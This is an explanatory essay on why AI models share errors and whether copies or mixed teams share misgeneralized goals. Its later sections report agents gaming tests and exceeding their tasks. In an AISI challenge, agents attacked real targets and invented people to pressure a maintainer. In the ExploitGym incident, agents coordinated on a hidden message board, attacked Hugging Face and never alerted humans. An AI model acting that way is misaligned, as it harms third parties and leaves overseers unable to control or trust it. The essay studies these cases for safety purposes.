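Sasahara and colleagues cite work on this "paradox of unanimity" by Gunn and colleagues. *Too good to be true* (2016) shows that overwhelming agreement becomes less reassuring if a systematic failure is possible. When a few witnesses at a police line-up all pick the same man, the case against him is stronger. But if a hundred witnesses who each had only a brief glimpse all pick him, it becomes more plausible that something about the line-up led them to him. The same reasoning applies to the code reviewers described earlier, whose unanimous approval was weaker evidence than a split vote.

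Ding tested how often single models repeat the same answer to real questions. In a graduate course, 53 participants each drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, which dates from April 2025. GPT-4.1 itself gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the GPQA cases. Its most common answer was right in 52% of those high-agreement cases and 48% of all cases, so a user could learn almost nothing from high agreement about whether an answer was right. GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning reached that level of agreement in 59% of the cases. Its most common answer was right in 72% of those cases and 58% of all cases.

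The larger model was thus more consistent than the smaller one but no more accurate. For 28% of the GPQA questions put to GPT-4.1, every participant who tested the question got a wrong answer with high agreement, even though they had written their own prompts. The answer key may have been wrong for at least one of these questions. For the rest, asking the same model again, even in different words, makes a wrong answer look better supported.

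## How shared training data makes different models alike

Kim and colleagues found that when two language models on the HELM leaderboard both miss a question, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Shared training data is a plausible cause, because developers collect much of it from the same public web. But models from different companies also have similar architectures, are trained on one another's outputs and go through similar post-training, and their developers compete on the same benchmarks. Comparing finished commercial models can't separate these causes, and developers disclose little about how they made them. Researchers who train their own models can change one factor while keeping the others fixed.

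### Experiments that change one ingredient at a time

Early experiments on shared training data used small classifiers and image models. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) trained simple models on records of people, for example to predict from US census data whether someone had a job or health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same sample of people or each on its own sample of the same size from the same population. They then divided the share of people whom every model misclassified by the share expected if the models erred independently. If two models each misclassify 10% of people, independent errors would overlap on 1% of people, so an actual overlap of 3% gives a ratio of 3. With two models, the ratio is above 1 exactly when the covariance of their errors is positive.

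Across three datasets and four types of model, sharing a sample generally raised the ratio but barely changed the models' individual accuracy. The effect on the ratio disappeared as the samples grew. Large random samples from one population contain nearly the same information, so models trained on them can end up alike even if no record appears in both. If this carries over to language models, two developers who each train on a huge sample of the web may get similar models even if their samples share no pages.

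Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. On photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed together more often than models built on a common base, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues expected. They suspect that the models trained from scratch picked up quirks of that collection, the only data they had seen, while the base model's much larger training data protected the others. For both images and text, failures were more uniform when they left the base model's weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top than when they adjusted all the weights.

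In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) studied 82 image models, comparing most of them with a standard model called ResNet-50. To rule out differences in ability, they mainly used models that classified 74% to 78% of images correctly. They measured the share of images that only one model in a pair got right. This share was smallest when the models differed only in their random starting weights, larger when they differed in training settings, larger still when they differed in architecture or training objective, and largest when they differed in dataset.

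Combining models with these differences improved accuracy. ResNet-50 was 76.5% accurate and ALIGN, which had learned to match pictures with text, was 75.5% accurate, but together they reached 83.4%. CLIP, a model of the same type as ALIGN, was better at recognizing man-made objects, while ResNet-50 was better at nature. CLIP also tended to be more confident on images that it alone got right, so weighing the two models' confidence often gave the correct answer. But the most dissimilar pairs usually differed in both objective and dataset, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the data alone contributed.

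To avoid most of the cost of training language models repeatedly, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, changed only the last stage of training. They started with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, that had finished pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They trained each on its own instruction data and on the other's, then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question shifts the answer.

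The finished models resembled others with the same base model more than others with the same instruction data, but no grouping separated them clearly. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean clearer separation, grouping by base model scored 0.10, grouping by instruction data 0.03 and random grouping 0.01. The two base models also differ in architecture and size, so their pretraining data may not explain the result.

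In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) varied the pretraining data and the training run separately. They used 150 small models from 75 pretraining runs, three on each of 25 collections of text, and gave all the models the same safety training. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 harmful requests. The correlation between two models' failure rates was 0.98 when the models came from the same pretraining run, 0.81 when they came from separate runs on the same text, and 0.78 when they came from separate runs on different text.

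A separate run thus changed which requests a model failed on much more than separate text did. The text mattered more for how often the model failed overall. Models trained on different text still failed on largely the same requests, but overlapping data is not necessarily the reason. The models had the same architecture and safety training, and some requests make almost any model fail. Some of the text collections may also be different selections from the same source. The experiment did not test factual mistakes, which may depend more on the text.

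### Human errors in shared text

Human errors can be scattered, as when people mistype a date in many different ways, or systematic, as when they repeat the same popular misconception. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models treat the two kinds differently by training each model on 5,000 math problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

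Krestnikov took the total probability that a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced, and measured the correct solution's share. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, so it partly filtered them out. Smaller models did not favor the correct solution. When the errors all followed one false rule for each type of problem, a model of the same 86-million-parameter size scored 49%, and no model of any size favored the correct solution.

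Scattered errors in training text partly cancel, as they do in a crowd, while consistent ones remain. When models could learn which wrong answer went with which problem, larger ones, with up to 3 billion parameters, did no better, and the correct solution's share fell from about 55% to 43%. The one exception was a false rule that affected only a single step of the calculation, which the models partly filtered out.

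This would explain why models from separate developers make the same mistakes. If a misconception is common and consistent on the web, a second sample of the web contains it too, so training a second model on that sample doesn't remove it. Krestnikov's models were far smaller than commercial ones, though, and learned from artificial problems in which right and wrong solutions were equally common. On the real web, a correct answer may be much more or much less common than a misconception.

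Evidence from commercial models is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, and suggests overlapping web text as one cause. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Because all the models face the same outcomes, their errors would be correlated even if their forecasts were unrelated.

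Suppose that half of the events happen and that two forecasters with no knowledge and no shared data each pick numbers at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast adds 0.15², so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0225), or about 0.92. The correlations for the commercial models are therefore weak evidence of shared data.

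### The Artificial Hivemind

Models can also give similar responses to requests that have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. They compared the responses by meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. The average similarity between two different models' responses to the same request was between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, whose developers are in China and the United States, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

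Responses to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but they are a weak baseline because any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains under the stricter comparison.

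Schaeffer and colleagues also found strong concentration on one idea. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. They dispute that the rest form a second cluster, because they found many less common metaphors instead. They chose time because it was the main example in *Artificial Hivemind*, and it was one of the least varied of their twelve topics.

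Neither study tested people, who might also write about rivers when asked about time. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Wenger and Kenett that did compare models with people and found that language models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that models agree "too much" only relative to some baseline and a particular choice of models and questions.

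Tieman and Markou found that differences in meaning barely predicted which models failed together, so models that write similar prose do not necessarily make the same errors.

### Learning from other models' outputs

Jiang and colleagues suggest that synthetic data, meaning text that models generated, may contribute to the similarity, but they didn't test this. A developer may collect another model's outputs from the web by accident, or use them deliberately as a cheap way to improve a weaker model. DeepSeek used them deliberately to make r1-distill-qwen-14b, one of the models in the voting experiments described earlier, by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on text from its own R1 model. If R1 makes a consistent mistake in that text, the Qwen model can learn it, much as Krestnikov's models learned a false rule.

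The study by Itzhak and colleagues provides some evidence about how much such training makes models alike. It included versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had trained on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The cognitive biases of these versions still resembled those of other models with the same base more than they resembled each other's. A limited amount of ChatGPT's text thus didn't override the biases that came from pretraining. Model outputs might have a stronger effect if they made up a large part of the pretraining text.

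A model trained on another model's outputs can also acquire traits that those outputs never mention. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a disposition, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences to remove any reference to the disposition, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student acquired the teacher's disposition. The effect did not appear when the teacher and the student came from different base models.

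A simplified calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the student still has the weights from which the teacher started, and the teacher's weights have since moved by a small amount Δ. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to a small change in each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between the two outputs, one small step changes its weights in the direction

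JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this direction and Δ is Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any topic therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, and the student tends to pick up whatever else Δ changed. If the student starts from unrelated weights, its J is different and the calculation no longer applies.

Models with different training and separate starting weights can therefore copy mistakes they read in each other's text, but they should be much less exposed to this hidden transfer. Models that different firms adapted from the same public base model are more exposed, even if they work on unrelated tasks.

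### Preference training and shared benchmarks

In preference training, a form of post-training, people or models compare responses and the developer adjusts the language model towards the preferred ones. Often a separate reward model learns to predict these preferences and scores the responses. If different companies' reward models give higher scores to the same style, training will push their language models towards it.

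Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each example and found that reward models matched these ratings less well where people's preferences differed, even when the responses were of similar overall quality. Reward models may therefore miss differences in taste, and training a language model on their scores does little to preserve less typical responses. Kim and colleagues also cite work by Wu and others in which a model's outputs were less varied than its training data, and became even less varied after preference training. But that finding concerns variety within one model, and two models could each become more repetitive and still settle on different answers.

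Competition on the same benchmarks could also make models alike. If developers keep whatever changes raise a test score, they remove the errors that the test detects and leave those that it misses. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues similarly suspected that the most accurate image recognition models might have looked alike because researchers had trained most of them in similar ways on similar data. No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of a common benchmark on language models.

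### Similar internal representations

Models might also become alike because they describe the same world. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called representations, and computes its output from them. Two models have similar representations if they place the same texts close together, even if the numbers differ. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that capable models converge on similar representations because text and images both reflect the same reality. They found that the better a language model was, the more closely its representations of captions matched vision models' representations of the pictures they describe.

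In later work, Jha and others translated representations from one model into another's, and Wolfram and Schein found consistent activity at similar depths in different networks. Kim and colleagues cite both findings as a possible explanation for correlated errors. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports regularities in how closely models' predictions follow word frequencies and similarities in meaning at each stage of pretraining.

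*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how 67 models distribute attention, the weight a model gives to each part of a text. On 850 ordinary documents, the typical model's agreement with the average of the others was 0.87. Ten training runs of a single model agreed at 0.94 to 0.95 in the two largest sizes tested, so different models were almost as alike as reruns of one model. In one group of models, agreement was 0.83 on real text and 0.60 on random tokens. Some of the similarity therefore doesn't depend on what the text means, although the real and random texts also differed in length.

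None of these measurements shows that convergence causes shared errors. Models should make fewer mistakes if they become alike by representing the world more accurately, but the mistakes will remain if they are absorbing the same misconceptions. Models with similar representations can also behave differently. Chang and colleagues' models had the same architecture, and even those trained on the same text in separate runs failed on noticeably different requests.

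### What would make models differ

Dividing an existing dataset among models can lose more accuracy than it gains, although giving each model its own data seems the most direct way to make them less alike. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite experiments by Nixon and others in which groups of image models, each trained on a different part of a dataset, did no better than one model trained on all of it. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) describe a related limit in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. A small group of people may be missing from the data, and no model can learn about the group from a sample that contains none of its members.

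Suppose one example in 10,000 comes from such a group, and a model is right about the group exactly when its training data includes at least one example from it. The table compares three ways of training five models.

| Training data | One model right | Majority right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 10,000 examples for all five | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| A separate 10,000 for each | 63% | 74% | 99.3% |
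| The same 50,000 for all five | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

Giving five models separate samples is better than giving them all the same sample of that size, but it requires five times as much data. With that much data, it is better to give all of it to every model. The models' errors are then perfectly correlated but very rare. The chance that all five fail depends only on the total number of examples, not on how they are divided. Bringing it below 1% takes about 46,000 examples, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 23,000 more. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of joint failure to γ requires a sample larger by a factor proportional to log(1/γ).

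The example concerns missing information. Pooling data doesn't correct a false rule that appears throughout the data, so separate sources could still help if their systematic errors differ. Only Chang and colleagues have measured this effect for language models, and they found that training on different text lowered the correlation between failures by just 0.03. Their text collections may have been too similar to show the effect of unrelated sources.

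Another option is to retrain on the same data with a new random start. This needn't lower each model's accuracy, but it requires a whole training run. Cohen and colleagues show that it helps only with errors caused by randomness in training, since a rerun can't supply missing information. The drop from 0.98 to 0.81 in Chang and colleagues' experiment suggests that such randomness matters for language models, though they didn't test whether combining the runs gives better answers.

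A ban on training with other models' outputs would remove one source of shared errors, but developers would lose a cheap way to improve weaker models. How much accuracy the models would lose, and how much more independent their errors would become, appears to be unknown. Given the results on subliminal learning, removing only the outputs that mention an unwanted trait would not be enough to keep it from passing between models with the same starting weights.

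Training models with different objectives is the best-supported way to make them less alike, but the evidence comes from image models. Combining two differently trained image models raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, and neither had to be unusually weak. Even CLIP, which classified only 63.3% of images correctly without extra training, raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7% when the two were combined. Nearly all leading language models learn by predicting the next token, and there seems to be no comparable test of combining language models trained with different objectives.

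## Whether copies of one model share misgeneralized goals

The errors considered so far are mostly wrong answers, but an agent can also get its facts right and pursue the wrong goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model learns a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended one, and competently pursues it in new situations where the two goals require different actions.

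Suppose an insurer trains an agent to settle claims fairly, in years when nearly every claim is simple and a quick decision is usually a fair one. Then a flood brings in thousands of difficult claims, and the agent wrongly rejects many of them. It may lack the skill to assess flood damage. It may mistakenly believe the policy excludes floods. Or it may know the policy covers floods and be able to assess the damage, but reject the claims because rejecting them closes the files quickly. Telling the agent what the policy covers would correct the mistaken belief but not the other two problems.

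Goal misgeneralization can occur even when all the training feedback is correct, because the feedback fits more than one goal. If the insurer had rewarded speed, the reward itself would have been wrong. Researchers call it specification gaming when a model exploits a wrong reward.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10, for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

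Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to go right. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin much more often.

To test whether the agent was instead heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. That part and the part that chooses actions share most of their early processing, yet they had learned different substitutes for the coin, so one set of weights need not contain one consistent goal.

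To separate a wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, τ. One assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward, and the other that it follows a fixed rule linking what it observes to what it does. Goal misgeneralization means that the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

p(τ | pursues some reward) > p(τ | follows a fixed rule)

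The method was tested on artificial paths through a grid. It gave a probability above 99.9% that the walker was pursuing a goal when the path led straight to the goal's old location, and 7% when the path wandered at random away from a memorized route.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) adds the condition that the model must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation. In one example, an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order. During training, a partner often showed it the order, and the agent learned to follow. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than random movement. Its inputs included the penalty it received for each wrong sphere, so it had the information it needed to stop. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck, which is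 a failure of capability.

Shah and colleagues use "goal" to mean a task that the model's behavior carries out well in a given setting. The model doesn't need to have a desire or an internal representation of that goal, so we can ask whether copies share a goal without first determining what happens inside them.

### The argument from shared weights

The argument for expecting copies to share misgeneralized goals is that training stores a model's goals in its weights, and copies have the same weights. If so, copies have the same goals, and adding more copies can't lower the proportion that have a wrong one.

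This seems correct for the CoinRun agent. A hundred copies would all run past the coin, and if they voted on which way to go, they would choose right. No copy errs in the opposite direction, so their errors don't cancel. The second step is true by definition for copies, and nearly true for models that a developer has trained slightly further from the same weights. Such models can also pick up dispositions from one another's outputs.

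The first step is less secure, because a wrong goal can also come from the prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten example dialogues. In each, the model's part was to get the values of exactly two unknowns from the user and then evaluate an expression such as x + y − 3. When the expression was 6 + 2, Gopher output "What's 6?" before answering. Its behavior fitted the goal of asking at least one question first, although the prompt told it to give the value once all the variables were known. Copies given the same ten examples would probably do this too, though copies given other examples might not. An operator who gives every agent one standard prompt can therefore create a shared wrong goal without retraining.

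Copies can also share a disposition that only some of them have occasion to show. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward by collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present and shields were valuable. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. If one copy ran short episodes and another ran long ones, only the second would reveal the problem.

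The conclusion that more copies can't dilute a wrong goal also doesn't always hold. Let q be the probability that a copy acts on the wrong goal in a particular situation. If the copies decide separately, adding more of them leaves the expected share that act on the wrong goal at q, but makes it more likely that at least one does. If they vote on whether to take the action, adding copies makes the group less likely to take it when q is below 1/2 and more likely when q is above 1/2, as with wrong answers. The table shows this for eleven copies.

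| Probability q for one copy | Expected number of the 11 | At least one acts on the wrong goal | A majority votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 20% | nearly 0% |
| 0.20 | 2.2 | 91% | 1% |
| 0.60 | 6.6 | nearly 100% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 9.9 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A vote among copies can therefore block a harmful action that each copy would take only occasionally, if the copies decide separately. It does not protect against an action that most copies would take.

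### Dispositions that appear in only some runs

Dispositions that don't show every time are common. In one experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, and all the choices came from one set of weights.

Language models can be even less consistent. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. This isn't strictly goal misgeneralization, because the fine-tuning data was itself bad, but it shows that a model can have a disposition in its weights that doesn't appear in most of its answers.

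The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found something similar in agents working on a long task. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code.

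The overall rate was 8%, but it varied widely between models. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). None were among the 44 runs with the other five models.

Mythos 5 did not do this in 34 of its 43 runs. Chance may explain some of the difference between runs, but the situations also differed. The runs used two simulated networks, and a faulty prompt led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Other agents went beyond the task even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left accounts and materials behind, with an invitation to others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The 21% is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

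It is also unclear whether the agents had the wrong goal or a mistaken belief. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions affected the real world, or to what extent they thought they were in a fictional test. An agent that attacks a target it believes is simulated may be pursuing the goal its testers intended.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case also took place in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave one another messages. About 1,200 used the resulting message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*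 (2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its two investigators worked with one from Redwood Research.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one research model that OpenAI had not intended for release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the attackers were a nearly homogeneous population. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for a larger share, about a tenth, of the transcripts that OpenAI selected because the agents had used the board. Its copies may have joined the attack less readily, stopped earlier, or arrived at a different time.

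#### How many copies took part

The figure of 700 in 1,200 is hard to interpret, because many of the 1,200 were no longer running when the attack began. Of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it started, over 90% joined. But the 1,200 were a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched. Most had reached the board by looking for ways to cheat, usually because their own task was impossible. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw. The rate of over 90% therefore comes from a situation that most copies were never in.

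The agents' choices weren't independent. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% within hours, after one agent confirmed a first way in. The weights didn't change during that time, but the messages the agents were reading did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the urn model of contagion, in which each vote makes later voters more likely to agree. An operator can't infer from the 90% how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face if each had decided alone.

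#### What the agents wanted

Most of the agents were trying to pass their test. METR had AI agents classify the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. They found that 97 were interested in the program that would score the test or in gaining access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. In 25 cases, another agent had assigned the work or the agents had divided it between them, and in 21 the agent was trying to help its peers. METR didn't check these classifications in detail.

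A shared mistaken belief also played a part. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and passed. Correcting this belief might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents would still have cheated.

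Each agent had its own task to pass, so the copies could have worked against one another. Instead, they mostly shared what they found, and several ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts because the results would help others. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated to sacrifice its run, but agreed after others urged it to. Coordination sometimes broke down, and agents complained when others overwrote their work. But METR believes the group achieved things that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. When mistaken answers don't cancel, the group is only as wrong as its members, but agents with compatible wrong goals can divide the work and do more harm than the same number acting separately.

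The cooperation may have come from training as well. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in some cases. METR did not investigate how any of the behavior arose, so we don't know whether this was goal misgeneralization. If training had sometimes rewarded cheating, the feedback itself would have been wrong. Shah and colleagues met the same difficulty with InstructGPT, an early language model that explained how to rob a grocery store. It might have misgeneralized the goal of being informative, but the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness above harmlessness.

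#### Agents that held back

A few copies acted differently. METR describes one that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but avoided an action that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, then dropped the plan after a fourth objected that this would be social engineering. Copies can therefore sometimes restrain one another, even during an attack.

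The agents did not report one another. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. Some thought it wasn't their task or saw no way to do it, and others raised their concern only on the message board.

This is relevant to proposals to use copies as overseers. Shah and colleagues discuss methods in which one model helps to evaluate another, often with the same weights. These methods are attractive because if a model "knows" that it is behaving badly, its copy should know too and could reveal it. In the incident, many agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, which suggests that a lack of knowledge isn't the obstacle. But nobody had asked them to monitor the others, and a copy asked to do so might behave differently.

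METR faced a version of this problem in its own investigation. Its three investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. METR found that these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were examining. It could not rule out that they had misled the investigators, though it found no specific case of lying.

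### The same probabilities in the same situation

Copies that share a goal may act differently, but they have the same probability of acting on it in the same situation. The situation includes the prompt, role, memory and whatever the agent has read from others.

The probability can vary widely between situations. Suppose an insurer runs 1,000 copies. On 99 days out of 100, each copy has a probability of 0.001 of wrongly rejecting claims in order to close the files. On the remaining day, after a flood, the probability is 0.9. The average over all days is about 1%. About one agent misbehaves on an ordinary day and about 900 on the day of the flood, whereas someone who knew only the average and assumed independence would expect about ten every day. The earlier formula for error correlation, with these probabilities in place of competence, gives ρ ≈ 0.81, even though the copies never communicate.

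A shared goal is also easier to study and correct than 1,000 separate ones. Testing one copy in a given situation provides evidence about how all the others would behave in it, and retraining the model once can correct them all. Varying the coin's position in a small share of levels was enough to change the CoinRun agent's goal considerably. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained with a method called ACE learned the right goal even though the coin was always at the end of the levels that gave it a reward. The agent continued to learn in the changed levels, but without any information about reward.

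The developer still has to find the situations in which the learned goal leads to different behavior than the intended one. Shah and colleagues note that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, so nobody thinks to vary them. In their example, an assistant learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when the user always met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic it keeps booking restaurants, although it can predict that the user would prefer a video call. Every copy of this assistant could have passed every test run before the pandemic.

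## Whether the goals of differently trained agents cancel out

Condorcet's theorem requires a question with a correct answer and a procedure that combines the votes. If an insurer buys agents from five developers instead of running copies of one model, the theorem therefore supports only in some cases the hope that the agents' wrong goals will offset one another as high and low estimates do.

Some questions about goals have a correct answer. If the insurer's owners would want a certain claim paid, paying it is correct whether or not anyone asks them. An agent's competence is then the probability that it votes as the owners would want, and an agent with the wrong goal is a voter with low competence. The earlier results on correlated votes apply unchanged. But if the owners disagree, there may be no correct answer. Also, most agents in an organization don't vote. They pay claims, send emails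 and change code, and each action takes effect on its own.

### Drift when nobody votes

Suppose each of N agents changes some total, such as the year's payouts, by a bias b plus an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. The biases add up to Nb, while the random amounts typically add up to about σ√N. With enough agents, even a bias that is negligible in one agent therefore outweighs the random variation.

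With b = 0.01 and σ = 1, an auditor would need about 40,000 actions for the bias to be two standard errors from zero. If 10,000 agents act once each, the drift and the noise are both 100. With a million agents, the drift is 10,000 and the noise is only 1,000.

Now divide the agents equally among M differently trained models whose biases are independent draws from a distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The average of the M biases has mean μ and variance τ²/M. In a very large organization, the expected squared drift per agent therefore tends to

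μ² + τ²/M

Here μ is the bias that models tend to share, for instance because their training data overlap, and τ² measures how much they differ. Mixing models shrinks the second term and leaves the first unchanged. The table gives the typical drift of a million agents (the square root of its expected square) when τ = 0.02. The noise is 1,000 throughout.

| Number of models | Biases average zero (μ = 0) | Biases lean one way (μ = 0.01) |
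|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 22,400 |
| 5 | 8,900 | 13,400 |
| 20 | 4,500 | 11,000 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10,000 |

Even if the biases average to zero, five models leave a drift about nine times as large as the noise. Reducing the drift to the level of the noise would take 400 separately trained models, far more than the number of leading models an operator can choose from.

The calculation also assumes that nobody intervenes. An insurer that tracks its payouts would probably notice a steady rise and correct it, so drift is more dangerous in quantities that nobody measures.

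### One misaligned model, a majority, or all of them

Some harms happen all at once. One agent may be enough to cause them, or many may have to go along. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it has learned a seriously harmful goal, and that a misaligned model's agents act on that goal whenever they can.

| Organization | At least one model misaligned | A majority misaligned | All misaligned |
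|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Five models with independent risks | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Five models, half of each one's risk from a cause that strikes all five | 28% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

In the last row, the common cause occurs with probability 5%. If it doesn't, each model is still misaligned with probability 5.3%, which brings its total risk to 10%. Almost all the majority failures come from the common cause, so adding more models could lower the probability of a majority failure only from 5.1% to 5.0%.

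Which column applies depends on the permissions the operator grants. If any agent can wire money or delete the customer database, the first column applies, and replacing copies of one model with five independent models makes a disaster four times as likely. If large payments need approval from three of the five models, the second column applies. If they need approval from all five, a bad payment goes through only if every model is misaligned, but any one misaligned model can block good payments.

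The expected share of misaligned agents is 10% in every row. When all the agents are copies of one model, usually none are misaligned and occasionally all of them are. If the damage is proportional to the number of misaligned agents, mixing models doesn't change the expected damage. Mixing reduces the expected damage if damage grows more than proportionally, for example because the other four fifths of the staff could stop a misaligned fifth.

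Well-aligned agents can stop harmful work only if they have the authority to do so. In the consultancies that Shen and colleagues built from copies of one model, some agents refused to work on a harmful proposal, but the others stopped emailing them and finished it without them. A well-aligned model in a mixed organization might likewise be able to object to the work but not block it.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested what restores such authority. A project manager and eight coders, all copies of one model, wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions required them to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping costs below a limit that made this impossible. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for those a single agent wrote using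 the same model. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the work and leave safety to others. Having them review one another's code did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The teams reliably matched a single agent only when one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file, and the manager had written down the safety requirements. The weights were the same in every arrangement, so much of what the organization pursued depended on how it divided the work.

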